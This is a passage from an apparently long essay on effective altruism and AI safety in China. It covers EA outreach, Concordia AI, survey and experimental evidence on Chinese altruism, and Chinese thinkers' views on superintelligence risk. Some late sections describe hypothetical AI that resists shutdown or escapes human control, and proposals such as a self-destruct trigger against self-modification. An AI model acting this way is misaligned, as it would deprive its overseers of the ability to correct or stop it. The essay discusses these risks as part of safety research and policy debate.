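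Some of the fellows wanted to continue, but the organiser advised them to reconsider, fearing that people would misinterpret their account of EA in a politically sensitive country. Official suspicion had made the group hard to run, but this last decision came from inside EA, for reasons much like Todd's. A merger with the philosophy club would have weakened the EA message but might have kept a dozen interested students together.

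Chinese people who tried to join EA abroad met other obstacles. Wang found the mostly white and male community argumentative and tiring to talk to. Jobs and contacts often came through social events, so people who didn't enjoy house parties, hiking or Dungeons & Dragons were at a professional disadvantage. The Czech organiser had noticed that people in EA treated fluent English as a sign of intelligence and discounted degrees from outside Britain and America. The go-betweens Lao Mein said were scarce would have had to overcome these obstacles as well as know China, so EA was partly responsible for the shortage.

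Western specialists on China found it easier to organise. The China & Global Priorities Group ran a six-week discussion course on AI and China in 2023, and volunteers turned its readings into a public list, which they updated in June 2025. The volunteers were not Chinese and expected that most of their readers wouldn't know Chinese well. This is roughly what the 2018 guide had recommended. One of the volunteers, Gabriel Wagner, now writes for Concordia's newsletter.

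Public signs of EA groups inside China in 2025 and 2026 are scarce. Someone who looked for Chinese chapters in an online directory of Asian groups found none, and a forum user replied that people in China were best approached through connections. Private groups may well exist, given how much advice organizers have received to avoid publicity, but staying hidden would keep them from recruiting many outsiders.

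### Two books and a fan fiction

Some translation still went ahead. An EA Forum account called gpcn reported that the growing number of people working on China and global priorities had helped get two important books translated. *Human Compatible* (*AI新生*, "AI reborn"), by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, explains the alignment problem to general readers. *The Precipice* (*危崖*, "perilous cliff"), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, is about existential risks of all kinds. Gpcn still advised against broad, simplified outreach, but said that people were planning more translations.

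Tse also wrote the Chinese version of OpenAI's charter and advised several writers of AI books about publishing in China, according to *Brian Tse*, a profile from GovAI, a British research centre on AI governance.

Some rationalists proposed translating *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* into Chinese. Many Westerners had joined the rationalist community after reading this very long online fan fiction by Yudkowsky, in which Harry investigates magic scientifically. Lao Mein came across the proposal and begged people never to do it, calling the story "insanely cringe" in a Chinese context but declining to explain why to outsiders.

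Another commenter replied that somebody had already translated the story and that the reviews were pretty good. A third, who claimed long experience of China, thought the story would select the right audience because it divided readers in both languages, but saw almost no value in it for building an alignment field.

The most useful comment described the story as a trade-off, because it attracts unusual people and puts off everyone else. That can be worthwhile where the unusual people include many good programmers. In America, fans of science fiction and fantasy overlap heavily with people who work on computers. If they overlap less in China, the story would put off more of the engineers an AI safety group needs. Good reviews are not enough to tell whether it does, because most people put off by the idea of the story would not have read it.

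### Concordia AI

The most successful organisation to come out of these circles rarely talks about EA. Tse spent his early career in EA and the institutions around it. 80,000 Hours had commissioned several weeks of research on Chinese careers from an expert whose background matches his. The expert had worked on China projects for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom studied existential risk, and for Open Philanthropy, where the projects were about farm animal welfare.

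In a 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Tse said his interest in AI began about ten years earlier, during his time at Tsinghua and a hardware company. He then became an affiliate of GovAI, which began at Oxford, and around 2019 he advised OpenAI on how to release early language models such as GPT-2. After returning to Beijing, he worked with the Beijing Academy of AI on one of the first sets of ethical principles for AI from a Chinese institution, and founded Concordia around the same time.

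Tse did not mention EA or 80,000 Hours in that account. SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a conference biography on a Singapore government website, does not mention them either, though it lists his former job as an investment banker at J.P. Morgan. Short biographies leave out a lot, and nothing suggests that he has renounced his earlier views. But a reader who knew only these two accounts would take him for a specialist in technology policy.

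Concordia's work gives the same impression. Tse divides it into three parts: helping to write Chinese standards and advising government bodies, helping AI companies adopt safety practices, and bringing Chinese and foreign experts together. Tse agreed with the interviewer that Concordia had much in common with FAR.AI, an American safety organisation, but pointed to Concordia's role in national policy and standards. An official on a standards committee can use advice about testing models without taking a view on how to do the most good.

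The staff also have credentials that people outside EA recognise. Kwan Yee Ng, a senior programme manager at Concordia, used to work with Wang Jisi, a professor of international relations at Peking University, and helped to write the international scientific report on AI safety, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile, *Kwan Yee Ng*. When Concordia addresses foreign readers, it talks about policy. In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, an article for *Time*, Tse attacked the argument that America can neglect AI safety because China supposedly does.

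Concordia has kept some contact with its original audience. In February 2022 one of its analysts spoke about Chinese institutions sympathetic to alignment at a conference of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a university programme close to EA. People in the same circles also read Concordia's English reports.

It is less clear who pays for this work. Concordia, formerly called Concordia Consulting, describes itself as an independent social enterprise, a term for organisations that usually sell services to support a social purpose. Both names suggest that it earns fees from clients. Fees would make it less dependent on foreign grants, which Chinese law makes hard to receive. But the names don't show how much of its money comes from clients and how much from donors, so it is hard to confirm whether Concordia depends on EA money.

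### Whether EA helped AI safety in China

Concordia is EA's strongest claim to have helped. It surveys the field, tests models and helped to write the Shanghai risk framework, and China might have no such group without the organisations that gave Tse his early work. The 2018 guide predicted that a few well-connected people would be worth more than a large following, and Tse is good evidence for that. But he is only one person, and he might have come to AI governance without those organisations.

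Most Chinese safety research seems to have developed alongside EA rather than through it. The Carnegie Endowment dates the concerns of a small group of scientists to the late 2010s, and this group included senior people who did not need a student fellowship to hear about superintelligence. When Gao Wen and his colleagues wrote about AGI in 2021, they based their summary of possible approaches to alignment on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and cited other classics of the Western field. Western ideas had therefore reached some of China's most senior AI scientists through ordinary reading.

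Concern about AI could also reach the Chinese press without a campaign. After *Time* ran an article co-written by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a Chinese academic newspaper asked the co-authors to write about existential risk from AI, one of them told Lao Mein. The piece came out in March 2023, a month before Lao Mein's post.

Lao Mein went further and argued that EA was holding AI safety back by putting off people who were otherwise open to it. Lao Mein also objected to informal "purity tests", in which some people in EA would hire only safety researchers who promised never to work on making AI more capable. Chinese researchers found this extremely repugnant. It would also be impractical, since many people with the relevant skills work at companies that build models, and ByteDance's new alignment department took in people who had worked on its chat models.

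The case for keeping some connection to the movement is that it might improve the quality of the research. One commenter warned Lao Mein that attempts to build the field elsewhere had attracted people who made no progress on the hardest problems. Rationalist writing at least explains what makes alignment hard, and someone hired only for the salary might choose easier work. The danger is real, but researchers can read those arguments without joining the movement. Teams at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Alibaba, which have no obvious link to EA, chose to work on one of the hard problems, supervising superhuman systems.

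Dropping EA also raises the question of what should replace it. Another commenter suggested adapting Communist Party slogans, so that the alignment problem would become "We do not know how to build an AI with Chinese characteristics". Lao Mein told Westerners not to try this. Concordia's plain language of standards and testing has fared better, and it accurately describes the organisation's work.

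It is hard to prove that avoiding EA caused this success, because no comparable Chinese organisation has promoted EA openly and failed. The closest case is the NYU Shanghai fellowship, which had already removed the label from its advertising, but its ties to Oxford still counted against it. Dropping the label is apparently not enough if the group remains a branch of a foreign movement. Concordia is based in Beijing, takes part in Chinese standards committees and works with a state-backed laboratory, so officials have reasons to deal with it that don't depend on trusting foreigners.

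There is very little evidence that the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, gave Chinese people another reason to avoid EA. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's largest donors and best-known members until the company failed in November 2022, and a court later convicted him of fraud. Under Lao Mein's second post, one commenter mentioned him as a reason to distrust people who proclaim their altruism, but did not answer when another asked whether this explained Chinese attitudes in particular.

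EA's image problems in China also predate FTX's collapse. Todd and Tse had described most of them by 2018, and the Shanghai fellowship, which was running when FTX failed, had trouble over foreign ties, not fraud. Six months after the collapse, Lao Mein attributed the trouble to "the idea of altruism itself" rather than to FTX.

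## Whether Chinese attitudes to altruism explain the gap

Surveys and field experiments give little support to the idea that Chinese people care less about others, and rather more to the idea that they distrust people and organisations that claim to care. Lao Mein claimed that people in China dislike altruism itself, which would seem to explain the shortage of volunteers, donors and idealistic graduates. If the claim is right, better translations and a friendlier university club would have done little for EA, but it rests mostly on the testimony of a few people on LessWrong.

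### Why altruism might put people off

When a reader doubted that Chinese people could object to doing good for the community, Lao Mein replied that they hold volunteering in contempt. According to Lao Mein, volunteering for extra work at the office earns respect and rewards, but volunteering at a local charity looks childish, because anyone whose time was worth something would not give it away.

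Lao Mein argued that giving money also looks naive because many people remember being poor. Lao Mein had lived on $12,000 a year by drinking and eating out less, and the family had once lived comfortably on a fraction of that. Lao Mein therefore saw no reason to give hard-earned money to people who were living better than that.

To help Westerners understand the attitude, another participant gave the example of writing free software. In China, the participant said, those hours could have earned money for your family, and people wonder why you would look after anyone else unless you had time and money to spare.

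Official campaigns may have made matters worse. Since 1963 the Communist Party has told schoolchildren to learn from Lei Feng, a young soldier famous for selfless good deeds. One participant said that parents and teachers regularly take children aside to remind them that it is all an act. A commenter called ChristianKl said that if most public altruism is an act, people become suspicious of anyone who does something altruistic. Someone else wrote under Lao Mein's second post that most Chinese families remember being duped by sophisticated people who claimed to be morally superior.

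Together these points make a serious argument. People who have often seen selflessness used as a cover will reasonably ask what a self-described altruist wants from them. EA will find this hard to answer, because it puts altruism in its name and asks people for money or a change of career. This suspicion need not extend to people who help quietly. The commenter who mentioned the duped families thought most people had nothing against altruists who claimed no status or moral authority.

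This argument is about distrust, and it could hold even if Chinese people care about strangers as much as anyone does. Participants in the discussion often merged it with the claims that Chinese people care less about strangers and that they find talk of changing the world ridiculous. These claims are separate, since someone can refuse to donate to any charity but still give generously towards a neighbour's hospital bill and dream of curing cancer.

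### Whether Chinese people care less about strangers

The largest international survey of altruism does not suggest that Chinese attitudes explain the gap. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports the survey, which asked about 80,000 people in 76 countries how willing they were to give to good causes without expecting anything in return, and how much of an unexpected 1,000 euros (adjusted to local incomes) they would donate. The Chinese sample had 2,574 people and excluded Xinjiang and Tibet.

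Falk and colleagues found that altruism and related traits were especially strong in Asia, and that China's average was above the world's. South and East Asia averaged 0.13 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely individuals vary) above the world mean, while Western Europe was 0.04 below it and the United States, Canada and Australia were 0.26 above it. Eastern Europe had the lowest regional average, 0.22 below the mean, which fits the theory that communist campaigns breed cynicism, but China had such campaigns too and still scored above the mean.

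People may say they would give away imaginary money but keep real money, and Lao Mein could reply that Chinese children learn the right answer at school. *Measuring Economic Preferences with Surveys and Behavioral Experiments* (Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether people's survey answers match what they do with real money. In October 2023, 395 students at Xiamen University answered the survey questions and made choices for real payments. To measure altruism, the experiment let them transfer money to a charity they had picked from a list.

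The researchers ran the same tests in Iran and Kenya. Many of the survey questions predicted real choices, some more strongly than others. Questions about hypothetical sums of money predicted them better than questions asking people to rate themselves. The reliability of the altruism score therefore depends on how the two kinds of question are weighted. The 2018 paper gives the windfall question 64% of the weight, while Falk and colleagues' appendix gives most of it to the self-rating. The experiment makes it harder to dismiss the survey answers as mere politeness, but students at one university are a narrow sample.

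China used to score much worse on questions about recent behaviour. The World Giving Index, which the Charities Aid Foundation compiles from Gallup polls, measures how many people have helped a stranger, given money or volunteered in the past month. In 2016 only 24% of people in China said they had helped a stranger, the lowest share anywhere, according to the World Economic Forum's *This map shows where the world’s most generous people live* (2016). The share was 25% in both Cambodia and Japan. Japan's low score is a reason not to treat the figure as a measure of kindness, since it also depends on how often strangers need help and what people count as helping.

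A famous experiment observed what people did instead of asking them about themselves. In 2019 Alain Cohn and three colleagues published the results of handing in more than 17,000 "lost" wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. A research assistant took each wallet to a bank, hotel, museum or similar place, told an employee at the desk that he had found it on the street, and left. Each wallet was transparent and held a shopping list and business cards with the supposed owner's name and email address. Some also held the equivalent of about $13. The researchers then counted how many employees emailed the owner.

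In most countries, people were more likely to write to the owner if the wallet contained money. China's response rates were at or near the lowest. Employees there wrote to the owners of fewer than one in ten wallets without money and roughly a fifth of those with it.

Critics objected that an email is a poor test of honesty in a country where many people rarely use email. In 2023 Yang and colleagues tested this objection by repeating the experiment with about 500 wallets in ten Chinese cities. They counted emails as before, but also checked whether employees had kept the wallet safe for its owner to collect. The email rate was again low, but about 78% of the wallets were recoverable.

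Yang and colleagues argue that people in collectivist cultures tend to look after a lost wallet and wait for the owner, while people in individualist ones tend to contact the owner. When they reanalysed the original data, they found that employees in more collectivist countries sent fewer emails. Within China, wallets were more often recoverable in more collectivist provinces.

The replication shows that most Chinese employees did not keep the wallets for themselves. But the experiment is better evidence about honesty at work than about altruism, because keeping lost property behind the desk is part of the job in many of these places, and an owner who had no idea where the wallet was would still need someone to write to them.

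### The Peng Yu case

People can also hold back from helping strangers because they fear the consequences. In November 2006 an elderly woman, Xu Shoulan, fell and broke her hip at a bus stop in Nanjing. A young man named Peng Yu helped her up, went with her to the hospital and gave her 200 yuan. She sued him, saying he had knocked her down.

In 2007 the court ordered Peng to pay about 40% of her losses, or roughly 46,000 yuan. A commenter under Lao Mein's post quoted an inaccurate account, in which he paid all her medical expenses after the court ruled that nobody would help unless they felt guilty. The judge's actual reasoning was nearly as damaging. Relying on "common sense", the judge argued that an innocent bystander would more likely have tried to catch the person responsible, or have left once her family arrived. The judge also treated the 200 yuan as a sign of guilt.

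The parties settled on appeal and kept the terms private. In 2012 a Nanjing official said that Peng had since admitted colliding with the woman. If so, the court may have reached the right result, though its reasoning was terrible. By then, people had been learning from the story for years that helping an old person could ruin them.

In 2011 two vehicles ran over a two-year-old girl, Wang Yue, in the southern city of Foshan, and 18 people passed without helping. She later died. An article that ChristianKl linked to cites an anonymous poll in which 71% of respondents thought the passers-by had been afraid of getting into trouble. But fear is also a convenient excuse for indifference, and the poll doesn't show which was the real reason. If people are afraid, a change in the law should make them more willing to help, but it wouldn't if they don't care.

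Lawmakers tried to reduce the danger. A 2013 Shenzhen regulation required anyone who accused a helper of causing an injury to prove it. Since October 2017, national law has protected people who voluntarily help in an emergency from civil liability if they harm the person they are helping. This rule, now Article 184 of the Civil Code, would protect someone who broke a rib while giving first aid. It would not settle a case like Peng's, where the dispute was over who caused the original fall, so the Shenzhen rule addressed people's fear more directly.

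### Giving and trust in charities

Distrust of organised charity is a better-supported explanation. The people who told ChinaTalk that corruption put them off donating did not say they lacked sympathy. In 2011, a young woman named Guo Meimei showed off luxury cars and handbags online while claiming to have a job connected with the Red Cross. The Red Cross Society of China denied employing her, but its donations fell sharply.

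For a long time, figures for giving and volunteering seemed to confirm Lao Mein's account. In 2016, only 6% of people in China told Gallup they had given money in the past month, compared with 91% in Myanmar. China, Greece and Yemen were the three least generous countries in the index for 2009 to 2018 as a whole, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Americans Are the Most Generous People in the World, Study Says*.

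China's figures then rose too fast for a fixed national character to explain. Civil Society's *UK drops out of top 20 most generous countries in the world* reports that China climbed 49 places over the decade to the 2024 index, more than any other country, and that its score tripled. The share of people giving money rose by 388%, and the share volunteering by 441%. According to a press release that allAfrica reprinted, China's score rose by at least 25 points. If that rise tripled the score, it must have reached about 37 or more out of 100, which is no longer unusual, since the worldwide figures for 2023 implied by Gallup's *Global Generosity* average about 43.

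Lao Mein wrote about contempt for volunteering at the end of this rise, so that attitude may have been out of date, or confined to ambitious technical workers. Some of the increase may also not have been voluntary in the ordinary sense. Schools, employers and neighbourhood committees can all organise volunteering, and a survey that records only whether people took part would include reluctant students.

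Rules and convenience clearly affect how much people give. Giving.eu, a European philanthropy site, credits the change mainly to looser rules on charities and fundraising, but the 2016 law also tightened supervision. Giving through a phone takes seconds, and a donor can choose a particular child or hospital. Single events matter too. In Morocco, where an earthquake killed thousands of people in September 2023, the share of people giving money rose from 2% to 18% in a year. If a country's score can move that much, a low score at one time is poor evidence of what its people value.

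Some Chinese donors are receptive to EA's way of choosing charities. On the EA Forum, Leo describes running an EA-inspired evaluator that helps people in China give to the most effective charities and publishes a blog in Chinese. An evaluator may suit donors who distrust charities, because they can rely on evidence rather than on anyone's good intentions. But it is much easier to show that a malaria charity works than that alignment research will prevent a disaster, so success with these donors might not carry over to AI safety.

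### Changing the world

There is hardly any data on whether Chinese people dislike talk of changing the world. Another international survey, separate from the survey of altruism, asks people whether they resemble someone who thinks it important to do something for the good of society. Falk and colleagues compared the two surveys in 35 countries and found a correlation of only 0.20, too weak to distinguish from chance. A country's willingness to give is therefore a poor guide to how its people regard those who want to change the world.

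The limited testimony available suggests that people object to unpaid sacrifice more than to ambition. One participant in the LessWrong discussion said that people in China obviously know they can change the world, since a scientist may have parents who worked in factories and grandparents who were peasants, but that the altruism was embarrassing. A Western commenter with experience of business in China said that people there had tended to consider Western idealists hypocrites until about ten years earlier, but now more often thought them sincere and deluded. An EA recruiter may therefore convince people that the movement is sincere and still fail to make it attractive.

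Chinese philosophy has its own version of EA's central moral idea. Mozi and his followers argued that wars and crimes happen because people favour their own families and states over others, and that people should instead practise *jian ai* (兼爱), usually translated as "impartial care" or "universal love". Mozi judged policies by their benefits to everyone, much as effective altruists do. To show that people already value impartiality, he imagined a man leaving on a dangerous mission who must entrust his parents, wife and children either to a friend who cares for other people's families as his own or to one who does not. Mozi claimed that everyone would choose the impartial friend, even people who argue against impartiality.

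Mozi's example proves less than he thought. It shows that people want others to be impartial towards their family, but a man who cared only about his own family would want that too.

Mencius, the most influential Confucian after Confucius, attacked the Mohists in the fourth century BCE for teaching that people should care for everyone equally. He said this amounted to denying one's father, and compared people who did it to animals. In his view, a son owes his parents special care, and someone who feels no more for them than for a stranger has lost something that morality depends on. The Mohist school faded away after China's unification in 221 BCE, and later dynasties made Confucianism their official philosophy. So Lao Mein's remark about China's aversion to altruism has some basis in intellectual history, at least for altruism that gives family no priority.

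But Mencius also taught people to care about strangers. He argued that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm, without any thought of reward or reputation. He wanted people to start with their own elders and children and extend the same care outwards. A Confucian and a Mohist would both save the child, but they would disagree about whether a man should neglect his own children to save several of someone else's. Many Westerners would side with Mencius on that question.

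Later Chinese culture also respects concern for people in general. In 1046 the official Fan Zhongyan wrote that a good man should worry before the rest of the world does and enjoy himself only after everyone else has. One commenter told Lao Mein that a well-known Chinese broadcaster still describes this as a large part of his outlook. The commenter expected the broadcaster's audience to welcome a series on nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Fan's ideal suits existential risk unusually well because he praised worrying about dangers before others notice them. But he was describing the duty of officials and scholars, so his ideal may appeal more to a senior scientist who advises the government than to a graduate looking for a first job.

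The same commenter pointed to *gongxian* (贡献), or "contribution", a word that textbooks and official speeches use for what people give to society. A person can contribute through a well-paid career, for example as an engineer who makes AI systems controllable, without joining a movement. But the word sounds official, so people who learned to see Lei Feng as an act may find it insincere too.

### What altruism can explain about AI safety

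Even if Chinese people were less altruistic on average, China could still have enough altruists to start a field. Falk and colleagues found that differences between countries made up only about 12% of the variation in altruism, and differences between people in the same country made up the rest. Careless or unreliable answers inflate the share within countries, but by the method in the paper's appendix, they would have to account for about three-quarters of all the measured variation for national differences to matter as much as individual ones.

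As a rough calculation, suppose EA appeals only to people at least three standard deviations above the world average for altruism. If scores followed a bell curve, about 1 person in 740 worldwide would qualify. In a country whose average was half a standard deviation lower, about 1 in 4,300 would. Recruits would be nearly six times as scarce there, but a country of 1.4 billion people would still have more than 300,000 of them, far more than the 2018 career guide's target of thirty people to try its path.

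Social penalties could keep people who care about helping others away from EA. A student whose friends and parents consider volunteering foolish may give up the idea however much she cares, and she will have trouble finding others who think like her. This is the best version of the cultural explanation because it doesn't assume that Chinese people are unkind. It accounts well for EA's weak recruitment, although official suspicion and the movement's own caution would have produced much the same result.

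Attitudes to altruism explain views of AI risk less well, because people who care only about themselves and their families still have reason to fear a superintelligence that could kill everyone. There is also a traditional reason to oppose extinction. Mencius called having no descendants the worst way to fail one's parents, and extinction would end every family line. A Chinese commenter, Lichdar, told Lao Mein that people would reject the stranger parts of EA, such as minimising suffering, but that a conservative argument for the survival of the species would work.

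Fear for their own lives still gives people little reason to work on preventing extinction. Suppose a researcher's career would lower the risk of extinction by one in a million. That would improve her own chance of survival less than driving a bit more carefully, so a selfish person would leave the work to others. An altruist who counts all eight billion people alive would value the same career as highly as saving 8,000 lives. Altruism is therefore a powerful motive for doing this work without pay, and a country where people hide or mock it will have fewer volunteers, donors and graduates willing to take a pay cut.

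A salary removes most of this difference, and Lao Mein's coworkers had made good pay their condition. One commenter thought that Westerners also put pay first but are less open about it, and that they play down the risk to justify taking better-paid jobs elsewhere.

The growth of Chinese safety research is consistent with this. The field grew without any sign that EA had become popular, and largely through the work of people who already had salaries. If dislike of altruism were the main obstacle to technical work, this research would be hard to explain, and ByteDance would struggle to fill its alignment jobs at any reasonable wage.

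Altruism may have mattered more at the start, when the field depended on donors like Moskovitz and on people who would work for little pay. China had few of either, which could help explain why so little technical alignment work existed there in April 2023. The founder of CSAGI, who funded himself, was one of the few people willing to do this work, but he had no Chinese donor like Moskovitz to support him.

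## Chinese scientists and philosophers who have taken up superintelligence risk

A young researcher will find it easier to work on superintelligence if respected scholars take it seriously. Some in China do, though Lao Mein believed that hardly any did and that the exceptions were writing for Western reviewers. A prominent Chinese philosopher wrote at length about superintelligence five years before Lao Mein's post, and at least 25 people in China have signed joint statements on extreme AI risks since the post. Most of the 25 hold senior positions in universities, laboratories or companies. China's philosophers have mostly worried about other effects of AI.

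### Zhao Tingyang's essay

Zhao Tingyang works at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution in Beijing. He is known for a political theory based on the ancient idea of *tianxia* (天下), "all under heaven", in which the whole world forms one political community. In 2018 Jeffrey Ding, who then led research on China at an Oxford programme on AI governance, devoted a full issue of his newsletter to Zhao's long essay on AI. Ding admitted in *The Bostrom of China?* that he had never heard of Zhao until a friend sent him the essay, though a professor of political philosophy told him that Zhao was very influential in China. Ding translated Chinese writing on AI every week and had still missed Zhao, so people who read only English had little chance of finding him.

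Zhao begins with four near-term worries. One is how a self-driving car should behave when it cannot avoid hurting someone, which he distinguishes from the trolley problem, where a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Another is unemployment. Zhao argues that Marx failed to predict high technology, which matters because Marx expected workers to gain power from factory owners' need for them. The other two worries are AI weapons and people growing apart.

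He puts superintelligence in a different class because it would be a rival to people and no longer a tool. In a later book he describes it as a self-aware AI more capable than AGI. People would then no longer be the world's only self-aware subjects, which he considers a crisis for human destiny. In the essay he calls superintelligence an existential risk and proposes conditions people should meet to make it safe.

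One condition is practically unlimited energy, perhaps from very efficient solar power, so that people and machines don't need to fight over it. This would remove one cause of conflict, but a superintelligence might also want land, metals or computer chips, and it would still have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

Zhao also wants engineers to prevent recursive self-improvement by building in a kind of bomb that destroys an AI system if it tries to modify its own programming. But AI systems now contribute to AI research mainly by helping to build their successors, as Zhipu's agents did when they made practice environments for GLM-5.3. A system that designed a better one would leave its own programming alone, so it would not set off the bomb. Zhao wrote years before such agents existed, and the device would need a wider trigger today.

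Zhao's last condition is a *tianxia* system for the whole world, a new kind of politics that he thinks the danger calls for. Countries in such a system would have no outside rival to beat, so they would have less reason to rush. Many Western supporters of AI safety also want international control, though few would start from ancient Chinese political thought. This condition would take the longest of Zhao's to arrange, and foreign governments might suspect that a Chinese theory of world order would put China in charge.

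### Philosophers with other worries

Most Chinese philosophers who write about AI have focused on how people will live with it. *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, a Noema essay by the editor of a book of Chinese philosophers' writing on AI, describes deep concern about manipulation through data, the loss of free will and the possible loss of purpose in human life. The editor noted that few of these discussions had reached Western media.

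The book's introduction, *Context and Inquiry*, helps explain the emphasis. In the Confucian tradition, people belong to the same order as the rest of the cosmos and should respect its laws rather than stand above it. Two contributors, Gan Chunsong and Zhao, point out that Confucians define a person by relationships with others. Someone who thinks this way has less reason to feel that a cleverer machine makes humanity worthless. One philosopher in the volume argues that advanced AI will end humanity in the sense that people will lose the special status they have claimed, and that the right response is to make such systems as ethical as possible. This may comfort people who fear humiliation, but it doesn't address the fear that AI could kill them.

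The fullest case against the Western framing comes from an outsider, Jan Krikke, a former foreign correspondent in Japan. In October 2025 hundreds of public figures signed a letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably. Krikke responded in Asia Times that such letters, whose signatories he described as mostly Western, reflect a moral fear of unregulated ambition. He argued that Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist thinkers see intelligence as part of nature, and that Chinese policymakers trust their institutions to steer AI as they steered industrialisation. In his account, they therefore ask how AI can serve social stability and productivity, while Westerners debate whether AGI should exist.

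Krikke's contrast fits the practical attitude of many Chinese companies but is weaker as an account of Chinese thought. He supports it by quoting the Confucian philosopher Tu Weiming on humanity's role in transforming Heaven and Earth, but the quoted sentence has nothing to do with AI. Zhao draws on the same tradition and still counts superintelligence as an existential risk. Confidence in institutions also addresses only part of the problem. A strong state can restrain a reckless company, but its orders will not be enough if engineers do not know how to correct a very capable system.

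The political theorist Ren Jiantao, whose argument Reading the China Dream summarises in English, thinks China's leaders are poorly prepared for the coming technological revolution because the country has not finished modernising its government. He fears that pride in China's recent rise will lead them to put the problem off, and he sees more and better democracy as the only solution, for the West as well. The literary scholar Tao, in *Beware the Authoritarian Biopolitics of the AI Age*, regards AI as both a path to a new totalitarianism and a tool of it. Tao thinks alignment could even make matters worse, since a government that wanted to control its citizens would welcome an AI that did exactly what it was told.

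Some academic philosophy about AI does not mention extinction at all. In *Ethical Challenges and Risks Caused by the Intelligence Revolution*, for example, Cheng (2024) calls for a new ethical framework because information technology has become entangled with people's actions, intentions and morality. She would base it on ideas such as a relational self and a different understanding of work and leisure. Lao Mein's claim therefore holds up fairly well for philosophers. Many have written about AI, but Zhao is unusual in giving superintelligence so much attention.

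### What individual scientists argue

Chinese computer scientists have engaged with the subject more directly, although their arguments vary in quality. Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor who chairs the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), was one of Gao Wen's six co-authors on the 2021 paper that called catastrophe the default result. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a critical but friendly survey, describes the paper's three sources of danger: people cannot interpret the models, the algorithms and hardware are unreliable, and an AI's "consciousness" may become uncontrollable. Gao and his colleagues recommended better understanding of AI systems, alignment and control, and common standards for how developers build and train them.

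The list resembles those of Western researchers, but Logogram found the paper's reasoning confused. The paper argues that AGI should develop a human-like consciousness so that it can learn better, but elsewhere says that consciousness would make it escape control. It suggests giving AI human values through evolutionary algorithms, which generate many variants and keep the best, then says this would be extremely difficult and that only a complete simulation of a human brain would work. The paper shows that its authors took the danger seriously in 2021, but it contains little that an engineer could use.

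Huang had been interested in the subject for longer. In a 2015 article he argued that nothing fundamental prevented machines from matching or surpassing the human brain, and that they might then improve themselves recursively. He hoped that a "superbrain" would be less narrow-minded than people, but added that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. By mid-2025 he preferred to speed up defences, saying that one should build a stronger shield instead of blunting the spear. Logogram points out that BAAI has produced little safety research under his leadership.

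Gao has also been less urgent in speech than in print. In July 2024 he described AGI as a distant possibility. Huang expects it around 2045. Both views are consistent with the 2021 paper, because a distant catastrophe is still worth preventing, but a scientist who expects AGI in twenty years will not feel much pressure to drop other work.

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences takes the strongest public position of the group. In February 2026 *China Daily* published parts of his interview with a *People's Daily* commentator. According to *Superintelligence development* (Jin, 2026), Zeng argued that AGI would be a tool, while superintelligence would be more like a living being with thoughts people could not follow. He said a small difference between its goals and human values could grow into a catastrophe because it would be so capable. He expected training based on human feedback to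 fail for superintelligence, and said it would be better to slow down than to rush into a situation nobody could reverse.

Zeng wants a superintelligence to develop its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism, because he thinks rules imposed from outside will not be enough. This is nearly the opposite of Zhao's proposal, since an AI that matures morally would presumably have to change itself, and Zhao's bomb would destroy it if it tried. Zeng's plan has its own difficulty, because nobody knows how to tell real empathy in a machine from a convincing imitation.

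Almost all of these accounts mention consciousness. Zhang Bo, a founder of the AI field in China and a dean at Tsinghua, has warned of catastrophic consequences if AI develops "subjective consciousness". The usual Western argument doesn't depend on consciousness, because a system that plans well towards a slightly wrong goal is dangerous whether or not it feels anything. Logogram suspects that Zhang means a combination of long-term goals, strategic planning and an AI's awareness of its own situation. If so, the disagreement is mostly about words. But readers who take the term literally and doubt that machines will ever be conscious may conclude that they have nothing to worry about.

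In a 2022 speech, Zhang also raised a concern that does not depend on consciousness. He said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when they became about as clever as humans, but that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He meant neural networks that nobody could explain or make reliable. Zhang has a commercial interest in saying this, as he is chief scientist at RealAI, a company that sells protection for AI systems.

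Zhou Bowen, who runs Shanghai AI Laboratory, is known for his "45-degree law", a slogan which holds that safety should improve as fast as capability, so that a graph of one against the other would rise at 45 degrees. An official from China's economic planning agency praised it at the World AI Conference in July 2025, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*. The law is hard to apply because safety and capability have no common unit, so a laboratory can choose scales that put it on the 45-degree line. Still, Zhou has funded safety research, and his laboratory publishes more of it than any other institution in China.

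### The joint statements

Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan have done much of their public work on the subject through joint statements. Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu, and Zeng both signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It included no reasons or specific proposals.

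The later statements are more specific. Yao and Zhang convened the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Stuart Russell. Scientists first met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, on 18–20 October 2023, according to a citation in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). They published their statement on the eve of Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Press reports that week, which appear to describe the same statement, said Chinese and Western scientists had called for an international regulator, compulsory registration and auditing of advanced systems, and procedures for shutting them down immediately. The signatories said that AI could threaten humanity's existence in the coming decades and asked developers to spend 30% of their research budgets on safety.

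The 30% demand applied to companies, but few organisations of any kind come close to meeting it. Even at Yao's institute, safety was a small part of the AI research listed for the first half of 2026.

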